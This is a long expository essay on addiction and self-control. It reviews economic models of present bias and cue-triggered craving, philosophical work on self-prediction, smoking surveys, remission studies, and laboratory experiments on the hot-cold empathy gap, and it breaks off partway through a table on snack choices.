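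Taking up a drug is more like using the coupon, and quitting is more like writing the report, so one would expect self-knowledge to help someone who is trying to stop more than someone who hasn't started. But O'Donoghue and Rabin don't think the unwinding in the coupon example is typical. They suspect that a little uncertainty about one's own future bias might weaken it, though they are unsure how far, and they think sophistication probably does more good than harm in most contexts, including addiction.

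### When an addict benefits from knowing herself

In the 2002 paper, O'Donoghue and Rabin separate two effects of sophistication. Someone who expects to use the drug in future has less to lose by using it today, which they call the pessimism effect. But she may also abstain today because doing so will help her abstain tomorrow, which they call the incentive effect. Which effect is stronger depends on the circumstances.

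Suppose the same smoker hasn't started yet, and δ is again 0.9. She would get −6 in each period she has the habit and −35 in the period when she quits. Smoking normally has a pull of 4, but this month, after a divorce, its pull is 20.

Without present bias, she would expect to quit next month if she smoked now. Smoking once would have a net value of 20 − (0.9 × 35) = −11.5, so she would abstain.

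If β is 0.5 and she is naive, she has the same expectation but halves the future cost. The net value of smoking now is 20 − (0.5 × 0.9 × 35) = 4.25, so she starts. Next month, quitting at once costs 35, while smoking for one more month and then quitting seems to cost only 21.75, so she decides to quit the month after. The comparison is the same every month, so she never quits.

If she is sophisticated, she knows that she would be unable to make herself quit once she had the habit. Smoking now is therefore worth 20 − (0.5 × 0.9 × 60) = −7 to her, so she doesn't start.

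The result reverses if there is no divorce and the pull of smoking is always 5. The naive agent is wrong about how readily she would quit, but she never starts, because 5 is less than half the pain of quitting. The sophisticated agent may reason that she will smoke every month from next month on, whatever she does today. Abstaining now then comes to −18 and smoking now to −17.5, so she smokes. If she trusted her future selves to abstain, she would abstain too. O'Donoghue and Rabin exclude this trusting outcome because it can't occur in a life with a known end, where she would smoke in the last month, therefore also in the month before, and so on back to today. With a pull of 4, this chain doesn't start, because she would abstain in the second-to-last month even though she knew she would smoke in the last.

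They consider this fatalism unlikely in practice. Most drugs are more tempting in youth, and someone who expects to reach an age at which she wouldn't start has no reason to think addiction is inevitable. They conclude that self-control problems can plausibly cause severely harmful addictions only if people are at least partly unaware of those problems.

This is a problem for the argument from addiction. On this account, the people whom present bias harms most are mainly those who mispredict their own behavior, so their cases don't show that full foresight is insufficient. But the result comes from a model that leaves out clinics and other outside restraints. Measuring how badly people predict their own cravings requires surveys and laboratory experiments.

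### Cues that bypass judgement

Bernheim and Rangel (2002), in *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes*, think many addicts are unlike a present-biased smoker, who does what she most wants at the moment of choice. These addicts sometimes say that they are making a mistake while they are making it. In the paper's model, a person in a cold state considers every option and consequence, but in a hot state she takes the drug whatever she would prefer on reflection. Her preferences are the same in both states, but in the hot state her attention narrows to the drug and the high, and she doesn't consult the rest of what she knows. This is close to Aristotle's comparison of the person in the grip of appetite with someone asleep or drunk.

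Each period of the model goes as follows:

1. She starts in the cold state and chooses how to spend the period. She can go to places where the drug is around, such as parties. She can avoid them, by staying at home with a book or going to a support group, which is less fun. Or she can enter a clinic, which costs money and makes the drug unavailable.
2. Chance determines whether she meets a cue, such as a smell or a television advert, that puts her in the hot state. This is likelier at the party than at home.
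3. In the hot state she uses if the drug is available. In the cold state she decides whether to use.
4. Using raises her level of addiction, which can make cues more powerful in later periods. Abstaining lowers it, but never to the level of someone who has not tried the drug.

In the cold state she understands all of this, including how likely she is to lose control. But outside the clinic she can only reduce the risk. If, again for illustration, a cue triggers the hot state in a fixed 30% of the weeks she goes out and 10% of the weeks she stays in, her chance of avoiding it for ten weeks is 3% if she goes out and 35% if she stays in. The clinic guarantees abstinence, but she has to leave eventually.

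Bernheim and Rangel show that a person in this position might go through several stages. At first she uses the drug deliberately, because it is enjoyable and a little of it does little harm. As the harm grows, she tries to abstain but still goes to the parties. She may then start avoiding them, and later enter a clinic. If her addiction gets worse anyway, another dose may eventually make little difference, and attempts to abstain may usually fail. She then goes back to using deliberately, which Bernheim and Rangel call resignation. In a later summary, *From neuroscience to public policy* (2005), they describe addictive substance use as sometimes rational and sometimes a mistake triggered by a cue, and one person can do both in the same month.

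Part of their evidence comes from the psychologist Walter Mischel's experiments, in which children could have one sweet immediately or two if they waited. Children waited longer when the experimenter covered the single sweet. This result fits the idea that a cue captures attention, but it fits equally well with Samuelson and Swinkels' explanation that leaving visible food uneaten is unpleasant.

The model's hot state is also very extreme. A drinker in that state could not put down the bottle when his employer walks in, and Austin's calm theft of ice cream doesn't look much like it either. The model also assumes that people always plan their evenings in a cold state, but many decisions to go to the pub presumably come after the craving has started. And it doesn't quite explain how a person can feel she is making a mistake while she makes it. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that this requires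 the hot state to end while she is still taking the drug.

### Telling the models apart

A person described by any of these models might smoke a pack a day and say she wishes she didn't. To find out which model fits her, one has to look at how she responds to changes in her situation.

One test uses price rises that a government announces in advance. A rational addict cuts down as soon as she hears the news, because her habit is about to become more expensive, whereas a smoker who ignored the future would carry on as before until the price changed. Bernheim and Rangel cite a 2001 finding by Jonathan Gruber and Botond Köszegi that users do cut their current consumption in response to future price increases.

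Gruber and Köszegi also found that forward-looking behaviour does not rule out present bias, so this evidence does not show that addicts are rational planners. A biased person gives the future less weight than she would like to, but still gives it some. In the version of the example where quitting costs 70, anyone with the habit keeps it. If an announced price rise adds half a unit to the cost of each future period, the total cost of a habit goes from 60 to 65. The smallest pull that would make a consistent planner start rises from 54 to 58.5, and for someone with a β of 0.5 it rises from 27 to 29.25. If smoking had a pull of 28 for her today, she would start without the announcement but not with it.

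A naive smoker who is sure she will have quit by January responds little to what cigarettes will cost then. O'Donoghue and Rabin use this to explain why temporary and permanent price changes have similar effects on consumption. If smokers were consistent planners, this similarity would imply that they cared implausibly little about the future, but a small present bias can account for it if smokers are naive about that bias.

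The other main test is whether people want commitment devices, arrangements made in advance that remove or penalise a later option. A consistent planner would never give anything up to lose an option, since she trusts herself to use it only when she should. She might enter a clinic to run down her stock of past consumption, but Bernheim and Rangel point out that she would like the clinic better if it also supplied the drug on request. She would not take disulfiram, a medicine that makes people ill if they drink. A sophisticated agent might do both, and so might someone who expects to be in a hot state. A rational addict who smokes would give something up to lose the craving, but only a smoker who distrusts her later choices, or who finds the mere presence of a temptation unpleasant, would give something up to lose the option of smoking.

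| Person | Response to an announced price rise | Pays to lose the option? |
|---|---|---|
| Rational addict | Cuts down early | No |
| Naive and present-biased | Cuts down early, but by less | No |
| Sophisticated and present-biased | Usually cuts down early | Yes |
| Prone to hot states | Can cut down early when cold | Yes |

Refusing a commitment device therefore doesn't show whether an agent is rational or naive, because both kinds refuse them. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that some choices can still identify the naive agent, because no consistent planner would get them wrong. Suppose she must do a job once in the next three days. Doing it today takes no effort and brings a later reward of 1. Doing it tomorrow takes 5 units of effort and brings a reward of 8. Doing it on the third day takes 1 unit of effort and brings no reward. With a β of 0.5, she passes up today's reward because she expects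 to do the job tomorrow. The next day the immediate effort puts her off, so she ends up doing the job on the third day for no reward.

Demand for commitment can also overstate how many people are trying to restrain their future selves. Bernheim and Rangel describe heroin users who enter rehabilitation with no intention of staying clean, because a break restores the high. A count of clinic admissions would wrongly include them. Field trials that offer people a restraint and record who accepts it are better evidence.

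Neither test does much to distinguish a sophisticated, present-biased smoker from one prone to hot states, because both look ahead and both want restraints. Researchers would have to vary the cues and the stakes at the moment of craving to tell them apart, since a reward for refusing could sway the present-biased smoker but not someone in a hot state.

### Predicting a lapse or deciding against it

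Economists treat a person's future choices as facts for her to predict, like the weather. Some philosophers object that whether she smokes tomorrow is up to her, so perhaps she should decide instead of predicting. Berislav Marušić uses the term "epistemic evasion" for settling a question about one's own free action by looking at the evidence when one should be weighing the reasons for and against the action.

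In *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, the philosopher Stephen White argues that this goes too far. He imagines a man who would do best to call his mother on Mother's Day and be kind, but who knows from experience that he will say something cruel on the phone. White thinks it is permissible for the man to send an email instead. The man can't settle in advance how he will behave on the call, because he expects to abandon whatever he resolves now. He can recognise this and still accept that he would be responsible for the cruelty.

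On one view, a person should do whatever has the highest expected value, given the odds of each thing he might do later. White attributes this view to Frank Jackson but thinks it permits too much. His counterexample is a dieter who needs to lower his cholesterol but has never been good at keeping to diets. The dieter reasons that he will probably fail within days, so there is little point in passing up the extra-cheese pizza at lunch. His prediction may be accurate, but he seems to be using it as an excuse.

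White explains that the cases differ because the reason for sending the email, to spare the mother's feelings, is also a reason for the ideal course of calling and being kind. The reason for eating the pizza is its taste, which the case for the diet has already outweighed. White proposes that when people plan around their own failings, reasons that would be outweighed if they could trust themselves shouldn't count in favour of the second-best option.

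White's constraint would rule out some of what sophisticated agents do. The filmgoer who takes the 3 because she would only give in next week is reasoning like the dieter, if she really does judge it best to wait. So is the smoker who starts because she will end up smoking anyway. White has no objection to the divorced smoker who stays away from cigarettes because she knows she would never quit. The constraint wouldn't reduce anyone's present bias, but it suggests that the fatalistic agent has a fault besides impatience, since she treats her future weakness as permission to give in now.

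White is less sure about a smoker named Patty, who is trying to quit but keeps a nearly full pack because she will probably relapse and cigarettes are expensive. His constraint doesn't rule out keeping the pack, since saving money is compatible with quitting. She may have miscalculated, because throwing the pack away would improve her chances by enough to be worth ten dollars. White is inclined to think her mistake is more than a miscalculation, and that someone committed to quitting should put the plan most likely to succeed ahead of limiting the cost of failure.

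He sets aside cases of compulsion, so his worries about evasion don't apply to a lapse in Bernheim and Rangel's hot state. If the smell of smoke will make Patty light up no matter what she has decided, she can predict the lapse as she would predict catching a cold, and she should get rid of the pack while she is still calm.

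## Surveys and follow-up studies of what people know, predict and later do

Patty keeps her cigarettes because she expects to relapse, so she is realistic about herself. Economists can model what follows if a smoker is realistic or naive, but finding out which kind is more common requires asking smokers what they expect and checking on them years later. Researchers have done both. Their surveys mostly test the first two of the four steps, knowing the harm and predicting one's own later choice. Counts of how many smokers eventually quit give some indirect evidence about the fourth, carrying out a remedy.

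### Regret about starting

In late 2002 Geoffrey Fong and colleagues telephoned more than 8,000 adult smokers in Canada, the United States, Britain and Australia for *The near-universal experience of regret among smokers in four countries* (2004). About 90% in each country agreed that they would not have started if they had their time again. Regret was more common among smokers who were older, had tried more often to quit or felt more addicted. Fong and colleagues thought this cast doubt on the view that people who start and continue smoking are doing what is best for themselves.

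The 90% figure depends partly on how interviewers asked the question. In *Regretting Ever Starting to Smoke*, Nayak, Pechacek and colleagues (2017) analysed a 2014 survey of 1,331 American smokers that included a "don't know" option. 21% chose it, 71.5% regretted starting, and about 8% said they would start again. The survey was also online, which may have affected the answers. People easily agree with a respectable statement when a stranger reads it out, so the lower figure is probably the better estimate of firm regret. Even so, smokers who regretted starting outnumbered those who didn't by about nine to one.

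Regret about starting is weaker evidence for the argument from addiction than it looks. Most of Nayak and colleagues' respondents said they had begun without much thought, and more than half had not considered how long they would go on smoking. Those who began without much thought were also more likely to regret it. If they remember correctly, they are not examples of people who foresaw the habit and took it up anyway. But their memories may be wrong. Some were recalling a cigarette from decades earlier, and a person who regrets a decision may prefer to think that she never really made it.

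### Wanting to quit, trying and succeeding

The argument depends on there being people who continue a habit while knowing its harm and wanting to stop. Many people at least say they are in this position. VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues, in *Adult Smoking Cessation*, used a 2022 household survey to estimate that 67.7% of the 28.8 million American adults who smoked wanted to quit. About half (53.3%) had tried in the past year, and 8.8% had quit during the year and stayed off cigarettes for at least six months.

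ODPHP, the federal office that tracks national health targets, reports a more recent success rate of 11.4% in 2024, up from 8.5% in 2020. The share who tried to quit hardly changed over the same period and was 54.9% in 2024. ODPHP adjusts both series for age, so they are comparable with each other but not directly with VanFrank and colleagues' numbers. Dividing the success rate by the share who tried suggests about 15 successes for every 100 people who tried in 2020 and about 21 in 2024. These ratios are rough, because someone who stopped three months before the interview counts as having tried but can't yet count as having succeeded.

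These findings all rely on what people told interviewers, and R. M. Hare would suspect that some of them didn't mean what they said. An attempt to quit is better evidence of wanting to quit than a stated wish, although ODPHP counts attempts that last only a day.

Not every failed attempt is due to weak self-control at the moment of craving. Only 38.3% of those who tried used counselling or medication, and about 5% used both, the combination that works best. Among people without health insurance, only a fifth used any treatment. Many people are therefore failing, at least partly, at the third step, choosing a remedy, or can't get the remedy they would choose.

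Success in quitting also differed by education. In VanFrank and colleagues' data, 67.8% of smokers with a graduate degree wanted to quit, as did 64.3% of those who had left school without a diploma, but 16.8% of the first group had succeeded in the past year, compared with 4.0% of the second. The small difference in wanting to quit can't explain a fourfold difference in success. Money, stress and living among other smokers seem like better explanations, though a survey taken at one time can't separate their effects.

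### What young smokers predict

Since 1975 researchers at the University of Michigan have surveyed students in their last year of American high school and followed some of them into adulthood. They ask the students whether they think they will be smoking in five years. The economists Gruber and Zinman report that 56% of the students who smoked said no, but only 31% had quit five years later. At least 25 of every 56 smokers who expected to stop were therefore wrong, and more if any of those who quit had expected to go on smoking.

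The heaviest smokers' predictions did not indicate whether they would quit. *Dramatic Rise in Teenage Smoking*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of this work, reports that among students who smoked more than a pack a day, 74% of those who said they would have stopped were still smoking five years later, compared with 72% of those who said they would still be smoking.

A stricter test counts only the students who were sure they would not smoke. In *The role of smoking intentions in predicting future smoking among youth*, Wakefield, Kloska and colleagues (2004) separated students in the classes of 1976 to 1993 who answered "I definitely will not" from everyone else. The table gives the percentage of each group who had smoked in the past month when the researchers contacted them again five or six years later.

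| Smoking in the last year of school | Said "definitely will not" | Gave any other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 6.1% | 11.5% |
| Once or twice | 17.5% | 26.2% |
| Occasionally, but not in the past month | 31.6% | 34.3% |
| Occasionally, including the past month | 41.5% | 53.9% |
| Regularly, including the past month | 70.3% | 78.7% |

How much students already smoked predicted their later smoking far better than what they said they would do. Across the whole sample, after adjusting for existing smoking, students who were sure they wouldn't smoke had about a third lower odds of smoking later than other students. But among the students who gave this confident answer, 6% of those who had never smoked and 70% of the regular smokers turned out to be wrong. Only 67 regular smokers in the follow-up had given this answer, so the 70% could easily be off by ten points.

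These students look a lot like the naive agents of the economic models. But a student who says she definitely won't be smoking may be announcing a decision, as Marušić thinks people should when a future action is up to them, so it would be unfair to judge her answer purely as a forecast. The follow-ups also lost more than a third of the sample. A 17-year-old has had little opportunity to learn how hard quitting is, and an adult on her sixth attempt may predict much better.

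Someone like the confident student fails at the second step, so her case can't show that full foresight is insufficient. But not all young smokers are like her. Nearly nine in ten of the regular smokers in Wakefield and colleagues' original sample did not say they would definitely have stopped. Some of them saw continuing to smoke as at least a serious possibility, and most of those the researchers reached again were still smoking.

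### What new information changes

*Diabetes and Diet* (2018), by the economist Emily Oster, found that American households bought fewer calories after someone in them was inferred to have become diabetic, but the average reduction was small. Oster used records of the groceries that households bought and scanned at home. The records contained no diagnoses, so she trained an algorithm to infer them from purchases such as glucose-testing products. If ignorance were the main obstacle, people should change their behaviour more than this when they learn something alarming about their own health. The reduction was concentrated in unhealthy foods, which suggests that people understood the advice and were making a real effort to follow it.

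Grocery records can't show who in the household ate what, or what anyone ate in restaurants, and a household with one diabetic member might reasonably keep buying ordinary food for the others. So the patient's diet could have changed more than the household's shopping. Still, the change in shopping is a modest response to a doctor telling the patient that she has diabetes.

Telling people about a harm they only might face seems to do even less. In *The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour* (2016), Gareth Hollands and colleagues combined 18 studies in which some people received a DNA-based estimate of their risk of disease. Six studies, with 2,663 participants, measured whether people stopped smoking. The odds of quitting were 0.92 times as high for those who received the genetic information, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 1.35, so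 a moderate effect in either direction remains possible. Hollands and colleagues found no significant effect on diet or exercise either.

This is good evidence against expecting much from genetic tests, but weaker evidence about knowledge in general. A smoker who learns that she has a gene for a somewhat higher risk of lung cancer already knew that smoking causes lung cancer. The test adds only a little to what she knows, so we would expect a small effect even if knowledge mattered a lot.

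Doctors have about as much medical knowledge as anyone. *Is Great Information Good Enough?*, by Michael Frakes, Jonathan Gruber and Anupam Jena, compared doctors who were patients in the US military's health system with similar patients who were not doctors. At best, the doctors did only slightly better at getting the care that guidelines recommend and avoiding the care that guidelines advise against. But following guidelines for tests and procedures depends partly on whoever is treating the patient, and it involves much less temptation than passing up a cigarette.

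A Swedish study of doctors' families points the other way. Yiqun Chen, Petra Persson and Maria Polyakova, in *The Roots of Health Inequality and the Value of Intrafamily Expertise*, relied on Sweden's use of lotteries to admit some medical students, which made it partly a matter of luck whether an applicant's relatives ended up with a doctor in the family. Those who did had better health in old age, and babies in these families were less often exposed to tobacco before birth. Besides supplying facts, a relative who is a doctor can nag, notice symptoms and book appointments. If the benefit comes from this, her family is getting help with choosing and carrying out a remedy as well as with knowing the harm.

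### The long fall in smoking

Looking at one piece of news at a time may make knowledge seem to have less effect than it does. In 1965, the year after the US Surgeon General's first report on smoking and health, 42.4% of American adults smoked. *Tobacco Product Use among U.S. Adults* (Agaku, 2026) reports that the figure was 9.9% in 2024, the first time it had fallen below 10%. This decline would be hard to explain if knowledge had no effect on appetite.

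Warnings were only one of the things that changed. Agaku credits a coordinated set of measures, and recommends smoke-free laws, higher taxes and help with quitting. Hansen, Sabia and Rees (2017) report in *Have Cigarette Taxes Lost Their Bite?* that the share of high school students who had smoked in the past month fell from 36% in 1997 to 11% in 2015, while the average tax on a pack rose from $0.62 to $2.56 over nearly the same period. Many experts credit the tax, but other influences on young people were changing at the same time. Comparing states that raised their taxes with states that didn't only partly isolates the tax's effect, because voters who already dislike smoking are more likely to accept the tax.

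Knowledge of the harms of smoking also helped bring about these other measures. Few people would have voted to ban smoking in restaurants if they had thought it harmless, and a smoker in 1965 would have faced less disapproval than one would today. So even with perfect data, it may not be possible to separate cleanly how much of the fall in smoking was due to information and how much to taxes and bans.

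The national smoking rate falls when smokers quit, but also when young people never start and when old smokers die. In 2024, only 3.4% of Americans aged 18 to 24 smoked cigarettes, compared with 13.3% of those aged 45 to 64. People who have never smoked have no craving to control, so their abstinence is little evidence about self-control over an established appetite. Some of the younger group may also have the appetite for nicotine and satisfy it differently, since 14.8% of them used e-cigarettes.

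Everyone in the country has had access to the same warnings, yet Agaku's smoking figures range from 2.9% of people with a graduate education to 28.7% of people whose highest qualification is the GED, a test taken in place of a high school diploma. Ignorance of the risks is unlikely to explain most of this gap, because smokers with little education want to quit almost as much as highly educated smokers do, though the GED group may believe the warnings less.

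### Knowing that smoking kills and thinking it won't kill you

A person can accept a general warning without applying it to herself. In *Denial in Addiction* (2016), the philosopher Hanna Pickard argues that the usual puzzle about addiction, why people continue despite the consequences, arises only if they know that the drug is causing those consequences. People don't automatically have this causal knowledge. A drinker may see that his marriage is failing and his health is getting worse, but blame his wife and his age. Denial can also protect him from pain, since admitting what the drinking has done would mean facing both the damage and the prospect of giving up something he relies on.

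If Pickard is right about a given drinker, the drinker fails at the first step, because he lacks the knowledge. His case would then not be evidence that knowledge is insufficient.

The smoking surveys provide some support for this. Nayak and colleagues cite research by Neil Weinstein and Paul Slovic in which smokers underestimated their personal risk. In their own data, smokers compared their chance of getting lung cancer with that of other smokers their age, on a scale where 3 meant the same risk. The average was 3.2 among those who regretted starting and 2.7 among those who didn't. Of the smokers without regrets, 14.9% thought a lot about what smoking was doing to their health, compared with 48.3% of those with regrets.

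But the same numbers limit how much denial can explain. All but a small minority of smokers in the survey regretted starting. Nearly half of those with regrets said they thought a lot about the harm, yet they still smoked.

Denial may also be a result of the appetite. Psychologists use the term cognitive dissonance for the discomfort of acting against one's own beliefs, and people can reduce it by changing the belief instead of the action. For example, smokers tell themselves that non-smokers get lung cancer too. If wanting the cigarette produces the comforting belief, another leaflet will do little, because the smoker will explain that away as well. This makes the first step less independent of self-control than it seems, because a drinker who is failing to control his drinking could, as a result, lose the knowledge he needs to control it.

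People who are just starting to drink or use drugs are usually right to think they won't become addicted. Burdman points out that about 220 million Americans have ever drunk alcohol, nearly 50 times the estimated 4.6 million who have a severe substance use disorder in a single year. This comparison understates the risk, because a one-year count leaves out people who were addicted earlier and have since recovered or died. Beginners also have no good way to know whether their genes make them unusually vulnerable. Starting may therefore have been a reasonable risk even for those who became addicted.

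### How many people eventually stop

The surveys so far fit the idea that many people act against their own considered preferences. They fit equally well with the idea that addicted people cannot stop. The main evidence against this second idea is that most addicted people eventually stop.

The CDC, the national public health agency, reported that 66.5% of American adults who had ever smoked had quit by 2021. The American Cancer Society's *Smoking Cessation* gives 65% for 2024. Even a low yearly success rate, about one in ten, adds up to a majority over a few decades.

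Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues (2011) made similar estimates for four substances in *Probability and predictors of remission from nicotine, alcohol, cannabis or cocaine dependence*. They used a large national survey in which interviewers asked people about symptoms throughout their lives, and selected everyone who had ever met the criteria for dependence. People counted as in remission if they no longer met the criteria, even if they still drank or smoked a little. The last column is calculated from the one before it, assuming that the same proportion of those still dependent recover each year.

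| Substance | Estimated to remit at some point in life | Time until half had remitted | Implied share remitting each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | 84% | 26 years | 2.6% |
| Alcohol | 91% | 14 years | 4.8% |
| Cannabis | 97% | 6 years | 11% |
| Cocaine | 99% | 5 years | 13% |

A little surprisingly, the legal drugs rank worst. Cigarettes are sold everywhere and don't make anyone miss work the next morning, whereas a cocaine habit quickly becomes expensive and can end in prison.

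The psychologist Gene Heyman has relied heavily on figures like these. In *Addiction and Choice* (2013), he argued that the yearly chance of remission stays roughly constant however long a person has been dependent. If addiction steadily destroyed the ability to stop, that chance should fall over time. He also stresses that people who recover, usually without treatment, tend to give ordinary reasons for stopping, such as money, children and the opinion of people they care about. Heyman concludes that addiction is a disorder of choice, which is one position in the wider dispute over whether it is a disease.

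### Soldiers who used heroin in Vietnam

The most famous evidence that addicted people can stop comes from American soldiers in Vietnam. By 1971 so many of them were using heroin that the army began testing their urine before they flew home. Anyone who tested positive had to stay for a short detoxification. The sociologist Lee Robins then led a study of enlisted men who returned to the United States in September 1971, and described it again in *Vietnam Veterans' Rapid Recovery from Heroin Addiction* (1993).

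Her team drew one random sample from the roughly 13,760 men who had returned that month and another from those who had tested positive. They interviewed about 900 men eight to twelve months after they got home and took urine samples to check their answers. In the general sample, almost half had tried heroin or opium in Vietnam and about a fifth had become addicted there, but only about a tenth had tested positive on departure. Since the men knew they would be tested and that failing would delay their flight, many addicted soldiers seem to have stopped for long enough to pass.

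About 5% of the men who had been addicted in Vietnam became addicted again within roughly ten months of getting home, and about 12% did within three years. Earlier follow-ups of patients leaving American hospitals for narcotic addicts had found that the great majority relapsed, often within months.

The usual explanation is that the men's environment changed. In Vietnam heroin was cheap, easy to find and so pure that soldiers could smoke it. At home it was expensive and diluted, people normally injected it, and buying it meant breaking the law with their families around. The men had also left behind the fear and boredom of the war, and the places and companions they associated with the drug. In Bernheim and Rangel's model, returning home removes most of the cues that could put them in a hot state.

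This can't be the whole explanation, because nearly half of the men who had been addicted in Vietnam used heroin again after they returned, and most of those men stopped without becoming addicted again. Robins thought the results should make people doubt what they believed about heroin, not just treat the veterans as a special case.

The army sent these men home, so none of them chose the remedy, which is awkward for the argument about foresight. The study is strong evidence that heroin addiction need not be permanent and that circumstances matter a great deal. It gives less reason to think that a soldier could have achieved the same result by deciding to quit while he was still in the barracks, with heroin on sale outside. The urine test is better evidence on that point, because it changed the incentive while the drug was still available.

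### The people these figures leave out

Doctors who treat addiction often find these recovery rates hard to believe because their own patients keep coming back. One reason for the discrepancy is that patients tend to have more severe addictions than the people in general surveys and are more likely to have another psychiatric disorder.

Timing adds to the difference because a count taken at one moment is more likely to include a long addiction than a short one. Suppose ten people become addicted each year, and nine recover after two years and one after twenty. At any given moment there will be 18 short cases and 20 long ones. A doctor who sees a representative sample of everyone currently addicted will find that more than half are long cases, although nine out of ten addictions are short. She and the survey researchers can both be right, as long as neither assumes that the people they see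 represent everyone.

Household interviews miss people who are in prison or living on the street, and they also miss people who have died. Nayak and colleagues note that smoking kills nearly half of those who never give it up, so leaving out the dead inflates the share of smokers who have quit. If 50 out of 100 smokers quit and 20 of the other 50 die early, the next survey will count 50 quitters among 80 survivors, or 62.5%, although only half of the original group quit.

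For heroin the distortion can be much worse. *A 33-Year Follow-up of Narcotics Addicts* (Yih-Ing Hser and colleagues, 2001) traced 581 men who had entered a compulsory treatment programme in California in the early 1960s. By the late 1990s, 284 had died. Of the 242 men interviewed, about 40% had used heroin in the past year. The courts had sent these men to the programme, so they were probably among the most severe cases to begin with, but "most people recover" would be a very misleading summary of what happened to them.

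Broad diagnostic criteria also raise the remission rates. Burdman reports that many experts consider the current criteria for substance use disorder too expansive. Lopez-Quintero and colleagues used an older edition of the criteria, which counted someone as dependent if they had at least three of seven symptoms in the same year. A student who drank more than she intended, needed more alcohol to feel the effect and spent a lot of time at parties might qualify, and then count as remitted when she got a job. Including people like her makes recovery look easier than it is for someone with a severe addiction.

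These objections don't undo the evidence against the claim that addicted people in general cannot stop. The veterans had been addicted to heroin, many had failed a urine test, and Robins's team found nearly all of the men it looked for. The objections do leave open the possibility that a minority can't stop for long periods, or can't without help. Following people for years shows who stopped, but it can't show whether someone who kept using would have refused the drug on a particular evening if offered a good enough reason.

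## Laboratory experiments on craving and on choices between drugs and alternatives

In a laboratory, researchers can test whether a drug user who is craving can still carry out a decision to abstain by offering him a reason to abstain and watching what he does. They can also test how well people predict their own later choices by asking a user the same question when he is calm and when he craves the drug, then comparing his answers.

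### What a calm person leaves out

Loewenstein (1996), in *Out of Control*, proposed the theory that most of these comparisons test. He groups hunger, thirst, pain, sexual desire, strong emotions and drug cravings as "visceral factors". Each feels good or bad in itself, usually bad, and changes how much a person wants particular things. A person is in a hot state when under the influence of a visceral factor and in a cold state otherwise.

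Loewenstein claims that a hot state affects what people do more than they think it should, and that this excess grows as the state gets more intense. Someone who is slightly sleepy may sensibly leave work early. Someone sleepier may struggle for self-control in ordinary ways, such as putting the alarm clock on the other side of the room, and someone very sleepy may fall asleep at the wheel without deciding to. So craving has degrees on this account, whereas in Bernheim and Rangel's model a cue either takes control of behavior or doesn't.

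He also claims that people in a cold state underestimate how much a hot state will change their choices, and forget how much earlier hot states changed them. He quotes a saying from Alcoholics Anonymous that the further someone is from their last drink, the closer they are to the next. As the memory of the misery fades, they lose their reason for staying sober.

Loewenstein thinks visceral states such as hunger and craving explain impulsive behaviour better than a general bias towards the present. People are impulsive about food, sex and drugs, and when they are angry, but much less so about other things. Biscuit shops blow baking smells into shopping centres to tempt customers, although the smell doesn't make the biscuits available any sooner. Children in Mischel's experiments found it harder to wait when they could see either reward, even the bigger one they were waiting for, but a photograph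 of the rewards helped them wait. Women who changed their minds about anaesthesia during childbirth did so only once labour had begun, whereas a bias that strengthens gradually should have changed some minds as the date approached. This finding is less of a problem for O'Donoghue and Rabin's model, which gives extra weight only to the present moment.

### The price of an extra dose

*Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving* (Jarrett, 2007) describes an experiment by Badger, Loewenstein and colleagues on 13 people with a heroin addiction who had stopped using. For eight weeks, the patients took carefully timed doses of buprenorphine, a substitute opioid. The researchers repeatedly gave them real choices between various sums of cash and an extra dose. The patients made some of these choices just before a regular dose, when they were craving, and others just after it, when they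 were sated.

| State when choosing | When the extra dose would come | Median value |
|---|---|---|
| Craving | Immediately | $75 |
| Craving | In five days | $60 |
| Sated | In five days | $35 |

Sated patients valued a dose they would receive in five days at $25 less than craving patients did, a reduction of about two-fifths. How they felt while choosing should not have affected what the dose would be worth to them on that day, because the next regular dose would be overdue by then and every patient could expect to be craving. Impatience can't explain the difference, because the wait was the same for both groups.

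The experiment didn't ask sated patients to predict their craving, so misprediction is the most obvious explanation of their choices but not the only one. A patient who accepted $35 might have foreseen the craving accurately and decided, while calm, that he would rather have the money than more opioid. Loewenstein's own theory allows for this, since he argues that people can give a future craving whatever weight they think proper. If so, the patient's choice was closer to a remedy than a mistake.

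The sample was also small and selective. Downey, Haynes and colleagues (2022), in *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting*, describe a study by Giordano and colleagues that also followed 13 buprenorphine patients for eight weeks and tested them after a five-day gap. Several researchers worked on both studies, so these were probably the same patients. Another 13 people dropped out because they failed urine tests or didn't come back. The medians therefore probably exclude the people who found abstinence hardest.

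### Smokers who had to predict

In *Exploring the Cold-to-Hot Empathy Gap in Smokers*, the psychologist Michael Sayette and his colleagues asked two groups of smokers to predict how much they would value a cigarette in a later session, when they would be craving. One group made the prediction while craving and the other while not craving. A comparison group made no predictions, and the experiment had 98 smokers in all. Smokers who weren't craving underestimated how much they would value a cigarette when they were craving, according to the summary in Kang and Camerer's *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap* (2013).

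These people had presumably craved cigarettes thousands of times, so inexperience can't explain their error, as it might for the confident 17-year-olds in the Michigan surveys. Sayette concludes in *Trouble Quitting?* (University of Pittsburgh) that smokers who aren't craving fail to appreciate how powerful their cravings will be. This matters because most smokers decide to quit when they aren't craving. But underestimating a craving is a smaller error than wrongly expecting to resist it. A smoker could expect an urge of six out of ten, feel an eight, and still have correctly predicted that she would smoke.

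People who are calm may fail to foresee how long an urge will seem to last. In *Effects of Smoking Urge on Temporal Cognition*, Sayette, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) told smokers that they could smoke in two and a half minutes. Those with a strong urge felt 45 seconds pass more slowly than those with a weak one. Waiting for an urge to pass is therefore harder than it seems to someone who plans it while calm.

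Kang and Camerer looked for a similar gap in disgust. They showed 27 people pictures of 50 foods, including pigs' feet and a large dollop of wasabi, and asked how much they would pay, up to $4, to avoid eating each one. People bid more when they might really have to eat the food than when they only imagined it. But the hypothetical round always came first, so the order may explain some of the difference.

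### Hungry workers and next week's snack

In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen tested how appetite affects choices for the future. They asked people to choose a snack, either fruit or junk food, to receive in a week. Some were hungry when they chose and some had just eaten. The snack would arrive either late in the afternoon, when they could expect to be hungry, or straight after lunch. The table shows the percentage who chose an unhealthy snack, as reproduced in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2003).

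| | Will be hungry when it comes | Will be full when it comes |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry now | 78% | 42% |
| Full now | 56% | 26% |

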